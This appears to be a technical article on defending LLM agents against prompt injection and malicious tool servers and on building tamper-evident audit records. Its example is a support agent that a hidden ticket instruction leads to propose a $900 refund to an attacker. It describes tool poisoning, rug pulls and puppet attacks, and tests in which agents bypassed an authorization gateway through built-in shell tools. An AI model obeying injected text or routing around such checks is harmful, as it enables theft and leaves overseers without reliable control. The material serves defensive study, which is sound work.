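The solver looks for a counterexample, a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. Suppose the old policy allows refunds of up to $200 to the account that paid. An update that lowers the limit to $60 has no counterexample and takes effect at once. If the update lowers the limit but also allows refunds to another account, the solver will find a refund to that account, and the update will need approval.

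Shi and colleagues tested these generated policies with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion of a policy. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

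The rate on AgentDojo was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. However, the experiment assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would always reject an attacker's address. The result therefore shows what perfect review could achieve, but it doesn't show how well Ana would review policies at the end of a shift.

Shi and colleagues say the first policy is strong partly because the test requests state their goals clearly. A policy written from a request like "resolve this ticket" couldn't include the $60 limit. They also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate product over another.

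*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on the grounds that handwritten policies are prone to error and that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver addresses much of the second problem by detecting any loosening before it takes effect, but someone still has to reject the change. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, attacks aimed at the update step raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when updates were approved automatically.

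### Tool servers that misbehave

All these checks assume that a tool does what its description says. In MCP, the server supplies the description and the model reads it, so a dishonest server has a direct way to influence the agent. Bühler and colleagues distinguish several attacks:

- In tool poisoning, the description contains hidden instructions, for example to read a confidential file first.
- In a rug pull, the server behaves well until users trust it and then changes the description. In one test case, a weather tool did this after its third call.
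- In a puppet attack, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. A server that tells the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a separate wallet tool.

A company can guard against rug pulls by storing a hash of each tool's description when it approves the tool. If the hash changes, the agent's software stops offering the tool until someone has reviewed it. The hash doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. Microsoft's toolkit scans descriptions for hidden instructions and lookalike names before the model sees them, but a scan for suspicious wording probably has the same weaknesses as a filter on tickets.

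The server's code can also be malicious even when its description is honest. In one attack, the code of a Google Maps server assembled a different internet address and sent requests there. Neither a hash of the description nor a scan would detect this.

AgentBound restricts what such servers can reach. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks access to everything else, so the altered maps server can no longer contact its hidden address.

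AgentBound can also use a model to draft the access lists from a server's code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 popular servers. Most didn't reply, but developers accepted 17 drafts and rejected 4, so the researchers report that 80.9% were correct. They also compared drafts for 48 servers with lists that two of the researchers wrote, and 96.5% of the individual entries matched.

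In the security tests, AgentBound blocked nine attacks that tried to reach forbidden files, commands or addresses. It missed the puppet attack because every server involved stayed within its permitted access. It would also miss the $900 refund, because the refund server is supposed to contact the payment system. A rule on the destination would help in both cases. AgentBound added at most 0.6 milliseconds on average to an ordinary operation, and up to about 430 milliseconds when a server started.

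### Signed mandates

A rule in a policy file doesn't necessarily show who authorized it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes stating the agent's authority in a document that the responsible person or organisation signs digitally. To make the design understandable to lawyers and auditors, Racioppi bases it on the mandate in Italian civil law, under which one party acts in the name of another.

A mandate specifies the principal, the agent, the period of validity and a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, limits on its arguments, an optional quota, and a class ("auto", "confirm" or "forbid"). The check, which does not use a model, permits calls that fit an "auto" permission, requires a person to confirm calls that fit a "confirm" permission, and refuses all others.

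An agent can issue a narrower mandate to a sub-agent, but it can't change "confirm" to "auto" in that mandate. The check also refuses calls when its list of revoked mandates is too old.

Racioppi keeps the language for argument limits small so that each decision can be explained in one line per condition. The language allows exact values, lists of values, numeric ranges, identifier prefixes, and requirements that a field be present or absent. A standing mandate could limit refunds to $200 each and $2,000 a day, but it couldn't limit them to what each customer paid, because that requires checking the order's record. To enforce that limit, the shop would have to issue a new mandate for each ticket.

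Mandato is still under construction and has no measured results. Racioppi aims to keep the delay for automatically approved calls to at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of cases.

### Two permitted calls that leak data together

Suppose a manager's agent may read the customer list and email customers. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent that uses one after the other can send the list to a stranger. A check that considers one call at a time will allow both calls. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit didn't connect sequences of calls, although Microsoft planned to add this. Muruaga's gateway addresses the problem by prohibiting certain pairs of calls, but this also blocks the agent from reading the list and then emailing one customer about an unrelated delivery.

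Information-flow tracking is more precise because it follows the data instead of counting which tools the agent has used. Surapani and colleagues trace the idea to Denning's lattice model, which ranks classes of information and determines where each may flow. Software gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may see it and one for whether its source is trusted. Anything made from several pieces takes the strictest label of each kind:

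```text
customer list:            staff only,   trusted
public delivery times:    anyone,       trusted
stranger's web page:      anyone,       untrusted
email using all three:    staff only,   untrusted
```

Each tool then accepts only certain labels. The email tool sends only data that the recipient may see, so it blocks the email above from going to a stranger but allows one that uses only the delivery times. The second label protects the refund. If the refund tool accepts a destination only from a trusted source, it will reject an account number copied from the ticket and accept the one in the payment records.

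A model mixes everything it reads, so the poisoned ticket could have influenced every word the model wrote after reading it, including the decision to make the legitimate $60 refund. If the software labels all of that output as untrusted, the agent can do very little.

CaMeL, one of the systems that Shi and colleagues compare with their own, avoids this by deriving the sequence of steps from the user's request, so untrusted data can't alter it. The ticket can supply values but can't add a step that emails the customer list. Another system, FIDES, attaches both kinds of label to data and tracks them while the agent runs. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and that FIDES requires someone to label the data sources beforehand.

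Both objections come from a competitor, but they are plausible. Setting the steps in advance suits "refund order 4471" much better than "resolve this ticket", where the right steps depend on what the customer wrote.

### Approvals that people click through

When the rules can't determine whether to allow a tool call, a person has to decide, and the value of that decision depends on what the person sees. A prompt with only "Allow this action?" and two buttons gives the user no reason to refuse. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the operation, its arguments, the kind of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the authority behind it. They also propose letting the user edit the arguments or approve the action only once.

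Ordinary software should fill in the approval prompt from the call and the shop's records, since a ticket containing malicious instructions can make the model misdescribe the payment. For a $150 refund, the prompt might show the order, the price paid and the last digits of the receiving account, with a warning that the account number came from the customer's message. Racioppi's design also shows the clause of the mandate that requires approval, so the reviewer can see why the call needs a decision.

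People are more likely to read approval prompts when there are fewer of them. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval, because the solver cleared the rest. Surapani and colleagues suggest sorting calls by risk. Simple reads would get narrow tokens and logging, moderate-risk calls would be checked at the server, and payments, deletions and messages outside the company would need a person's approval.

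Even payments may need further sorting by amount. Suppose 20 people handle the shop's 400 daily refunds, 30 of which are above $100. If every refund needs approval, each person gets 20 prompts a day. Requiring approval only above $100 reduces that to one or two for most people. An attacker who learns the threshold will ask for $99, so the conditions on price and destination must also apply to small refunds.

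## Audit records for reconstructing an incident

The check refused the $900 refund, and Ana may never have noticed. The shop still has to find out where the request came from. The same hidden text may be in other tickets, and a refused payment to a stranger from Ana's session could look like an attempt by Ana to steal. Forensic reconstruction means working out from records what happened. For an agent's action, the records have to answer six questions:

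- Who asked for the work?
- Which agent acted, and in which version?
- Whose authority did it use?
- What had the model read before it proposed the action?
- Which rule allowed or refused the action?
- What changed as a result?

Audit records matter even when nothing was lost. Surapani and colleagues point out that a company that can't explain its refusals can't tell which ones were mistakes.

### Audit records, debugging traces and chat transcripts

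A chat transcript would contain Ana's request and the agent's reply that the customer has received $60. The $900 call wouldn't appear, because the agent's software never displayed it.

Developers use debugging traces, which include tool calls, to find slow or broken steps. A trace might show that a refund tool returned an error after 40 milliseconds. But developers can switch tracing off, keep only a sample of requests or delete the data after a week, and they often have no reason to record whose authority a call used.

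An audit record stores the details of one request or action, the identities behind it and the decision made about it. The shop needs one for every consequential call, with the same fields each time. Ordinary logs tend to capture only the last step. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a log entry that shows a payment ran but doesn't connect it to a request or an approval. The investigators in Bradshaw's procurement case had plenty of chat and tool logs but no record of authority.

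The draft also keeps the records separate from the agent. An agent's account of its own behaviour is useful for monitoring, but it won't settle a dispute with an outsider, who has no reason to trust it.

### Fields at each boundary

Some fields belong in every record. Others depend on whether the record describes the model's input, its output or a tool call.

| Field | Boundary | Reason for recording it |
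|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier and parent record | All | Connects the records of one task and shows which event led to which |
| User | All | Identifies the person who asked |
| Agent, version and running instance | All | Shows which instructions and tools were in use, and which process to examine |
| Input, with the source of each part | Input | Shows what the model read and who could have written it |
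| Model name and response | Output | Shows what the model proposed before any check changed or blocked it |
| Delegation chain and scope | Tool call | Shows whose authority the call used at that moment |
| Arguments | Tool call | Distinguishes a $60 refund from a $900 one |
| Policy version, decision and reason | Wherever a check runs | Lets someone repeat the decision under the rules then in force |
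| Result | Tool call | Shows whether the action took effect |

The user field should contain a permanent identifier, since names change and two employees can have the same name. Stevens combines the organisation and employee identifiers from the login token.

Recording the policy version isn't enough to repeat a decision, because the check also looked up the order's price and Ana's limit. If her manager raises the limit to $1,000 next week, an investigator who looks it up after that won't be able to tell why the check found $900 too high. The record should therefore include the values the check used. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose separate records for changes of authority, such as a new grant, an approval or a revocation. Reading these records in order shows what an agent could do at any point in a task.

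An audit record can hold a digest of a long input or result, with the full text kept in a separate store that fewer people can open. The digest is useless if someone has deleted the original text.

Each party should record what it observed. The payment system's record describes the request that arrived, while the agent's describes the request that the agent reports having sent. If one shows $900 and the other $60, the investigator can start with that discrepancy.

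### Reconstructing the $900 refund

Suppose the shop has these records of Ana's ticket:

```text
Trace 7c1e, December 4, 2026 (times in UTC)

ID  Parent  Time      Recorded by     Event
r1  none    14:02:07  support app     Ana asks the agent to resolve ticket 882
r2  r1      14:02:08  login service   issues token: Ana -> support-agent
r3  r1      14:02:10  ticket system   returns ticket 882 to support-agent
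r4  r3      14:02:13  model gateway   model reads ticket, proposes $900 refund
r5  r4      14:02:13  refund check    refuses $900 refund
r6  r5      14:02:15  model gateway   model reads refusal, proposes $60 refund
r7  r6      14:02:16  refund check    allows $60 refund
r8  r7      14:02:17  payment system  pays $60 to the original card
```

Each line stands for a longer record. The full version of `r5` might be:

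```json
{
  "event_id": "r5",
  "trace_id": "7c1e",
  "parent_id": "r4",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:02:13Z",
  "recorded_by": "refund-check",
  "user": "ana",
  "agent": {
    "id": "support-agent",
    "version": "14",
    "instance": "w-3307"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "support-agent"],
  "scope": ["refunds:create"],
  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "4471",
    "amount": "900.00",
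    "destination": "account-7730"
  },
  "values_checked": {
    "user_limit": "200.00",
    "amount_paid": "60.00",
    "paid_from": "card-1182"
  },
  "policy_version": "refunds-31",
  "decision": "refuse",
  "failed_conditions": [3, 4, 5],
  "result": "not_forwarded"
}
```

An investigator can go through the lines in order:

1. `r1` shows that Ana had signed in and asked the agent to resolve ticket 882. Her message contains no amount and no account number.
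2. `r2` shows that the login service gave the agent a token to create refunds on her behalf. The agent was therefore using her authority, within her limit.
3. `r3` contains a digest of the ticket and identifies its author as an outside customer. The investigator opens the stored copy, confirms that the digest matches and finds the hidden instruction to send $900 to account 7730.
4. `r4` shows that the model received this text and then proposed the refund. The ticket is the only part of the recorded input that contains the account number, so the number came from there and not from Ana.
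5. `r5` shows that the check refused the call under version 31 of the refund policy. The call failed the conditions on Ana's limit, the amount paid and the destination.
6. `r6` shows that the model read the refusal and proposed the legitimate refund instead.
7. `r7` shows that this call met every condition. At $60, it didn't need Ana's approval.
8. `r8` comes from the payment system and confirms that $60 went to the customer's card.

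The refusal in `r5` proves only that this check didn't forward the call. The agent might have had another route to the payment system, so the investigator also searches that system's records for account 7730. If the account doesn't appear there, the shop can say that the attacker received no money through the payment system.

The records clear Ana and identify the ticket, but not the attacker, who may have sent it from a stolen email account. Searching the stored tickets for the same account number would show whether anyone else's agent had read the same instruction.

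### The same incident with a field missing

Suppose the records omit the user and the delegation chain, although the check used both to make its decision. In a second version, the records include the user but no trace or parent identifiers. Ana had three tickets in progress at the time.

| Question | Without the user and delegation chain | Without trace and parent identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Someone signed in to the support app | Ana, but in one of three requests |
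| Which agent acted? | Support agent, version 14 | Support agent, version 14 |
| Whose authority? | That of someone with a $200 limit | Ana's |
| On what input? | Ticket 882 | Probably ticket 882 |
| By which rule? | Refund policy 31, conditions 3, 4 and 5 | Refund policy 31, conditions 3, 4 and 5 |
| With what effect? | No $900 payment, and $60 paid on the order | No $900 payment, and $60 paid on the order |

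If the audit record leaves out the user, the shop can still show that a ticket contained the instruction and that the check worked, but it can't show who was using the agent. It also couldn't tell if the same employee's sessions had produced five such refusals in a month, which should prompt somebody to ask whether that employee was planting the tickets.

Without the trace, the investigator has to connect events by time and content. The account number appears in both the ticket and the refused call, which suggests a link but doesn't prove that the model had read ticket 882 before it proposed the refund. If the attacker had sent the same text in all three tickets, the investigator couldn't tell which one the model had followed. An instruction with no distinctive string, such as one to refund the full price to the original card, would be even harder to trace to a ticket.

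### Calls that trace to no person

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can connect to a task a human authorized. These calls look legitimate, so nothing prompts an investigation, and the researchers therefore consider them more dangerous than unauthenticated calls.

Survey evidence suggests that the gap is common. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. It reports that 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments. Surapani and colleagues describe the 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor" and infer that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The survey only partly supports this. The 28% includes organisations that can trace an action only to a system,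 so the share that can trace it to a person may be lower. It also excludes organisations that can trace actions in most environments but not all, so some of the remaining organisations may still be able to trace many actions.

Identifying the agent behind an action isn't much easier than identifying the person behind it. According to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a trade article on the same survey, 31% could trace an action to an agent afterwards.

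A later survey suggests that shared accounts are one likely cause. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, based on 228 respondents in January 2026. It also found that 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run under human identities. Companies that sell identity products for agents paid for both surveys and helped write the questions, and neither announcement explains how the respondents were chosen. The percentages are rough, but shared accounts would produce exactly this problem.

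Some actions don't directly follow a human request. The shop's nightly search for failed refunds starts on a schedule, so its records should name the job, the person who set it up and the agent's current owner. The owner, the support manager, is accountable for the job but didn't ask for any particular refund. Putting the manager's name in the user field would make it look as if they had requested every refund.

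### Joining records across agents and clocks

The support app creates the trace identifier when Ana sends her request, and every later component has to pass it on. Over HTTP, software can use a header that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised as Trace Context:

```text
traceparent: 00-7c1e5b0f92d84a6ea3d1c4f07b28e915-4f2a90c6e81b37d5-01
```

The first two digits give the version. The long string is the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task. The shorter string identifies the parent and changes at each step. The last two digits hold flags, one of which shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. If the support agent delegates the refund to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's records keep the same trace identifier and show the delegation as their parent.

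Kühlewind and Birkholz consider this header a possible basis, but it has no fields for identity, delegation or the state of authorization. They suggest adding those in further headers or inside the access token. The `audit` section of their sample token holds the trace identifier, the parent and the chain from user to agent. The token is the safer place because the authorization server signs it, so a deceived agent can't change the trace without invalidating the signature.

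The chain can still break at an older system. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on steps that use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. Such a step may authenticate the caller but drop the user's name. The shop could put a small adapter in front of the old system to record the incoming token beside the outgoing API call, but this helps only if nothing else uses the API key directly.

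Inaccurate clocks can also mislead an investigator. If the payment system's clock ran five seconds slow, it would record the $60 payment at 14:02:12, four seconds before the check allowed it. An investigator who sorted the records by time would think the money left the shop without permission. The parent identifiers give the right order, because `r8` has `r7` as its parent. Investigators still need synchronised clocks to compare separate tasks, which have no parent in common.

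### Records that cross organisations

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company's records may be complete and still not show whose agent made the mistake. The traveller needs all three sets of records, joined by a shared identifier, to know whom to ask for a refund.

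Flanagan thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But the identifiers used to settle a dispute also reveal information to companies that aren't involved in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that an outside service can learn the rough size of a workflow from its trace identifier and the earlier participants from its delegation chain. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain with an opaque value when the task leaves the organisation. The shop could send its bank such a value and keep the table that links it to Ana. The bank could then report a problem without knowing who Ana is, but reconstructing the incident would require the shop's cooperation.

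Surapani and colleagues rate existing methods as strong within one organisation but lacking where records must cross between several. Intermediate agents can also lose information even when they keep every identifier. If the support agent tells a sub-agent only to "process the refund", the sub-agent's records will have the right trace but not the limits that Ana's request implied.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

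W3C's PROV data model, a standard since 2013, provides a general vocabulary for the history of a piece of data. It has entities (things such as a ticket or a proposed call), activities (such as one run of the model) and agents. An agent in PROV is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, so Ana counts as one too. Part of the refund case looks like this:

```text
used(model-run, ticket-882)
wasGeneratedBy(refund-call, model-run)
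wasAssociatedWith(model-run, support-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(support-agent, ana)
```

Software can follow these statements from the refund call back to both the ticket and Ana. Surapani and colleagues observe that following every `actedOnBehalfOf` statement gives the delegation chain, so the same records can serve both purposes. However, a task with dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a large graph that is slow to search. One remedy they discuss is to keep full histories only for high-risk actions. The shop would then keep full histories for refunds and outgoing email, and a summary for each order lookup.

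OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports what it is doing. Its traces consist of spans, each of which describes one timed operation. The project's conventions for generative AI give common names to the details of these operations, so that tools from different vendors can read them:

| Attribute | Value in the refund case |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
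| `gen_ai.agent.id` | `support-agent` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The identifier of this call |

The shop probably collects much of this already for debugging. The conventions make the content of prompts, arguments and results optional because it can be long and sensitive, so a default setup may record that the agent called the refund tool but not the amount. Sampling can also remove evidence. A team that keeps only 10% of its traces to save money would, on average, lose the traces of nine in ten attempted thefts. The shop can use the same trace identifier in its debugging and audit systems, but it should write a separate audit record for every refund and add the user, the delegation chain and the policy decision.

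### The AUDIT session at the IETF

No standard yet covers all these fields for agents. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May 2026, for an IETF session on the subject. The IETF declined it on July 6, according to the request's history. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September, and the session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November.

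It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, the IETF's name for an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions. It allotted ten minutes to the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, and fifteen to use cases, including provisioning cloud services in companies. The longest item was half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter of a possible working group.

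The draft is an individual proposal with placeholder field names, and its relationship to Trace Context and OpenTelemetry is still unsettled. A company that builds its records now should expect to rename fields later, but that is much easier than recovering a user's identity that nobody recorded.

Guidance for investigators is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include monitoring, evidence collection and an update to NIST's general guidelines for responding to security incidents.

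### Why the model proposed the refund

The records show that the model received the hidden instruction and then proposed a matching refund, but not why it proposed it. In PROV terms, the software can record as fact that the model run `used` the ticket, because the software sent the ticket to the model. The stronger statement that the refund call `wasDerivedFrom` the ticket is an inference, though the account number makes it a safe one here. For a $60 refund to the original card, nobody could tell from the records whether the model proposed it because of an honest complaint or a hidden instruction to issue the same refund.

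Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kühlewind and Birkholz would include it in the audit records when the model exposes it. This reasoning can suggest what to examine, but it was generated by the same model and may omit what actually influenced the tool call. An attacker can also plant text that gives a plausible reason for a payment.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the result. Existing cryptography can provide the first, but a signature doesn't establish the second. If Ana approves a $150 refund, a signed record can show that her account approved that amount to that destination, but not that she read the warning about the account number. Her original request to resolve the ticket is even weaker evidence of what she intended.

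An experiment can provide evidence missing from the records. In a copy of the system that issues no real refunds, the investigator could give the same model the original input 100 times, and the input with the hidden text removed 100 times. If the model proposed the $900 refund 34 times with the text and never without it, the text was almost certainly the cause. One run of each wouldn't be enough because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same weights can produce different outputs from identical inputs. The test also requires the complete original input, the same settings and access to the same model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn since the incident.

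## Protecting audit records from tampering and misuse

The records of Ana's ticket are good evidence only if nobody has changed them. An administrator who sent a refund to a friend might want to lower the amount in the log, and an intruder might want to remove the lines that show how the intrusion happened. Muruaga lists the audit trail among the assets that need protection but assumes that an attacker can't compromise the store that holds it, an assumption the shop can't make about its own administrators.

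### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the digest of each record also covers the digest of the record before it. Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, which describes a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, computes it like this:

```text
hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *r*ᵢ is the record, *i* is its sequence number, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest and ‖ joins them. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous digest. Every record needs a fixed format, because two programs that put the fields in different orders would get different digests from the same facts.

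A SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal digits and is impractical to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that keeps only the last three digits of a sum. The three records are refunds of $60, $190 and $45.

```text
hᵢ = last three digits of (7 × hᵢ₋₁ + i + amount),  with h₀ = 0

h₁ = 7 × 0   + 1 + 60  =   61  ->  061
h₂ = 7 × 61  + 2 + 190 =  619  ->  619
h₃ = 7 × 619 + 3 + 45  = 4381  ->  381
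```

The $190 went to the administrator's friend, and the administrator changes the amount to $19.

| Record | Original log | One amount edited | Whole log rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60, digest 061 | $60, digest 061 | $60, digest 061 |
| 2 | $190, digest 619 | $19, digest 619 | $19, digest 448 |
| 3 | $45, digest 381 | $45, digest 381 | $45, digest 184 |

After the single edit, recomputing the second digest gives 448, but the log contains 619. If the administrator corrects that digest too, the third one no longer matches, because it should now be 184. The formula is public, so the administrator can correct that one as well. The rewritten log in the last column has no mismatched digests, and only someone who had stored the original 381 elsewhere could tell that the log had changed.

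The toy function would give a refund of $1,190 the same digest as one of $190, so the administrator could swap them without changing anything else. SHA-256 is designed to avoid this weakness, and nobody has publicly shown how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

Removing records from the end is even easier than rewriting them. If the third record is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain. Kodathala's verification software reports missing sequence numbers separately from altered contents, but a log that stops early has no gap in its numbering. The remedy is again to store the latest digest and its sequence number elsewhere.

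### Anchors, locked storage and transparency logs

Anchoring means storing the latest digest where the people who run the log can't change it. Since the digest depends on every earlier record, this one short value covers them all. Kodathala suggests keeping it in storage that locks each object or in a transparency log. Racioppi suggests sending regular checkpoints to a timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the time. If the service is "qualified" under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, the law presumes that the time is accurate and the data intact unless someone shows otherwise.

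An anchor protects only the records that precede it. If the shop anchors its log on the hour, an administrator has almost an hour to alter the record of what happened on Ana's ticket at 14:02. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests shorter intervals or a second signing party, but has not yet chosen an interval. Each anchor is a single digest, so the shop could reasonably store one every minute.

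A mismatch with an anchor shows that the log has changed, but not what the original amount was. To recover that amount, the shop needs another copy of the records. Append-only storage lets the shop add records but not change or delete them before a set date. Some storage services let a privileged account remove this restriction, so the dishonest administrator could still tamper with the copy if they have that account.

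Honest mistakes also stay in such a store, so the shop has to correct them by adding records. In Racioppi's design, a manager can approve an action after the check has refused it. The log then contains both the refusal and the signed approval.

A transparency log is an append-only log that outsiders can verify without trusting its operator. The best-known ones list the certificates that identify websites. Software combines the records' digests into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, is left. In a log of 1,048,576 records, an outsider needs only 20 other digests to verify that a particular record is under the root. With the simple chain above, an outsider would need every later record up to the anchored digest, including records about other customers.

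A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent witnesses have to compare the roots. Instead of running such a log itself, the shop can publish its latest digest in an existing one without revealing anything about its customers.

### A valid chain with a missing record

Hash chains and anchors provide tamper evidence, so people can detect later changes to a record. They don't ensure completeness, which means that every action that should have a record has one. If the agent pays a refund through an old connection that bypasses the check, the payment leaves no record and the chain is still valid. Kodathala found this problem in tests with two agent programs. When their built-in shell, file and web tools were still on, the model used those for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. A chain also preserves any record that was false when it was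 written.

Whether the audit log is complete depends on how the company connects its systems. In Racioppi's design, tool servers accept connections only from the proxy that keeps the log. Racioppi plans to test this by restarting the proxy and interrupting the decision service, then comparing the calls that reached the tool servers with the calls in the log and counting any missing record as a defect. The shop can run a similar check every night. If the payment system lists 400 refunds and the audit log lists 399, someone has to trace the refund that wasn't logged.

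Even a complete, unaltered log may not provide non-repudiation. If its user field contains only the word "ana", written by the shop's own software, Ana can argue that it proves nothing about her.

### Proof that an outsider can verify

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. If Ana and her employer disagree about a refund, the evidence has to convince someone who doesn't take either side's word for it.

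Kodathala's gateway authenticates each user message with an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key that the user's software and the gateway share. The gateway recomputes the code to confirm that the message came from the user's software. A match wouldn't prove this to a judge, because the gateway could have produced the code itself. A public-key signature avoids this problem by using one key to sign and another to verify.

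| | Shared-key code (HMAC) | Public-key signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create it | Anyone with the shared key, including the verifier | Anyone with the private key |
| Who can verify it | Only those with the shared key | Anyone with the public key |
| What an outsider learns | One of the key holders created it | Somebody used the private key |

Kodathala acknowledges that HMACs don't provide non-repudiation to third parties. Yet the gateway also issues QR-code receipts so that someone who wasn't present can later verify that a particular person authorized an action. Because the receipts also rely on HMACs, the verifier would need the secret key or have to trust the gateway's answer. In 25 trials the system accepted no receipt forged with a wrong key, but the trials didn't test forgery by an operator who has the right key.

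Kodathala rejected ordinary signatures for receipts because a signature on an image file fails as soon as a messaging service compresses the image. That is a good reason not to sign the file, but receipts could still use public-key signatures, since a common type takes up 64 bytes and would fit inside the QR code.

The shop can use HMACs, which are fast and simple, for messages between its own systems. It should use public-key signatures for approvals that somebody may later dispute.

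Even then, a valid signature shows only that somebody used Ana's private key to sign particular data. If the key is on the shop's server, an administrator may be able to sign as Ana. If it is on her laptop, malware could use it, and so could a colleague who finds the laptop unlocked. The approval screen might also show $60 while the software signs a request for $600. A separate security key that requires a PIN makes misuse by others harder, and having Ana sign the exact text shown on a screen that the agent can't alter prevents the mismatch in amounts. Neither measure shows that Ana read or intended what she approved.

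An approval's date matters if someone steals the key. If Ana reports the theft on Friday and the shop has an approval dated Thursday, the thief could have created it on Saturday and backdated it. A timestamp issued on Thursday by an outside service would rule that out, but it wouldn't show that the theft happened after the approval.

Racioppi wants employers to sign agents' mandates with qualified signatures so that they can't later deny having granted the authority. Racioppi treats signing as a legal act of delegation but concedes that this isn't settled law. A signed mandate would also be weak evidence about any single refund, because it shows what the employer allowed in general, not that anyone wanted that refund.

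### When the log store is unavailable

When the audit store is unavailable, the agent can either stop work or act without a record. Muruaga has the agent stop, and the gateway refuses any action that it can't tie to evidence produced by infrastructure outside the agent. Racioppi also treats a gap in the log as a reason to refuse.

An attacker who overloads the audit log can act unseen if agents keep working without records, or shut down every agent in the company if they stop. Which is worse depends on what the agents do. A log store that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a shop handles 400 refunds a day, spread evenly, about 150 a year would have to wait, and a complete record is worth that delay. An agent that blocks stolen payment cards is a harder case because thieves can keep spending while it waits.

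The shop should make this choice for each tool before an outage happens. As a compromise for low-risk calls, the check can save records on its own disk, continue the hash chain there and send everything to the main store later. An intruder who controls that machine could delete the records before they are sent, so the shop might allow order lookups to continue this way for ten minutes but hold all refunds.

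The check should wait for confirmation that the store has saved the record, because a store with a full disk may still respond to a reachability test. The check should also write one record before the refund and another with the result. If the system crashes in between, the first record shows that a payment may have gone out, and an investigator can look for it in the payment system. Without the first record, a crash could leave a payment missing from the audit log.

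### US guidance on evidence

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The agencies include the fifth, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", in incident response, along with a practice on shutting down unwanted activity.

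The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on October 20 and encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. However, the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Under their definition, an action is an incident only if nobody instructed the agent to take it, and they count text planted by an attacker as an instruction. The attack on Ana's agent would therefore be an ordinary security incident, which the guidance doesn't address.

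Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence because it erases the program's working memory, which may hold the only full copy of what the agent had read. In the refund case, the shop could first cancel the agent's credentials and block it at the payment system, then copy its memory and logs, and only then stop the program.

Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, reports that CISA's guidance for federal agencies centres on whether an agency can use its logs when an attack occurs. Even a well-protected log can be unusable, for example if the only employee who can decrypt it is unavailable.

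### Full logs and privacy

An investigator would like a record of everything the agent read. For a support agent, that includes customers' addresses, complaints about their neighbours and descriptions of injuries from faulty products. A full audit log therefore holds a second copy of customers' personal data, as well as a record of how Ana spends her working day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

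One way to store less is a hash commitment, which Racioppi uses for sensitive arguments in tool calls. The log contains a digest in place of the value:

```text
commitment = SHA-256(random value ‖ "account-7730")
```

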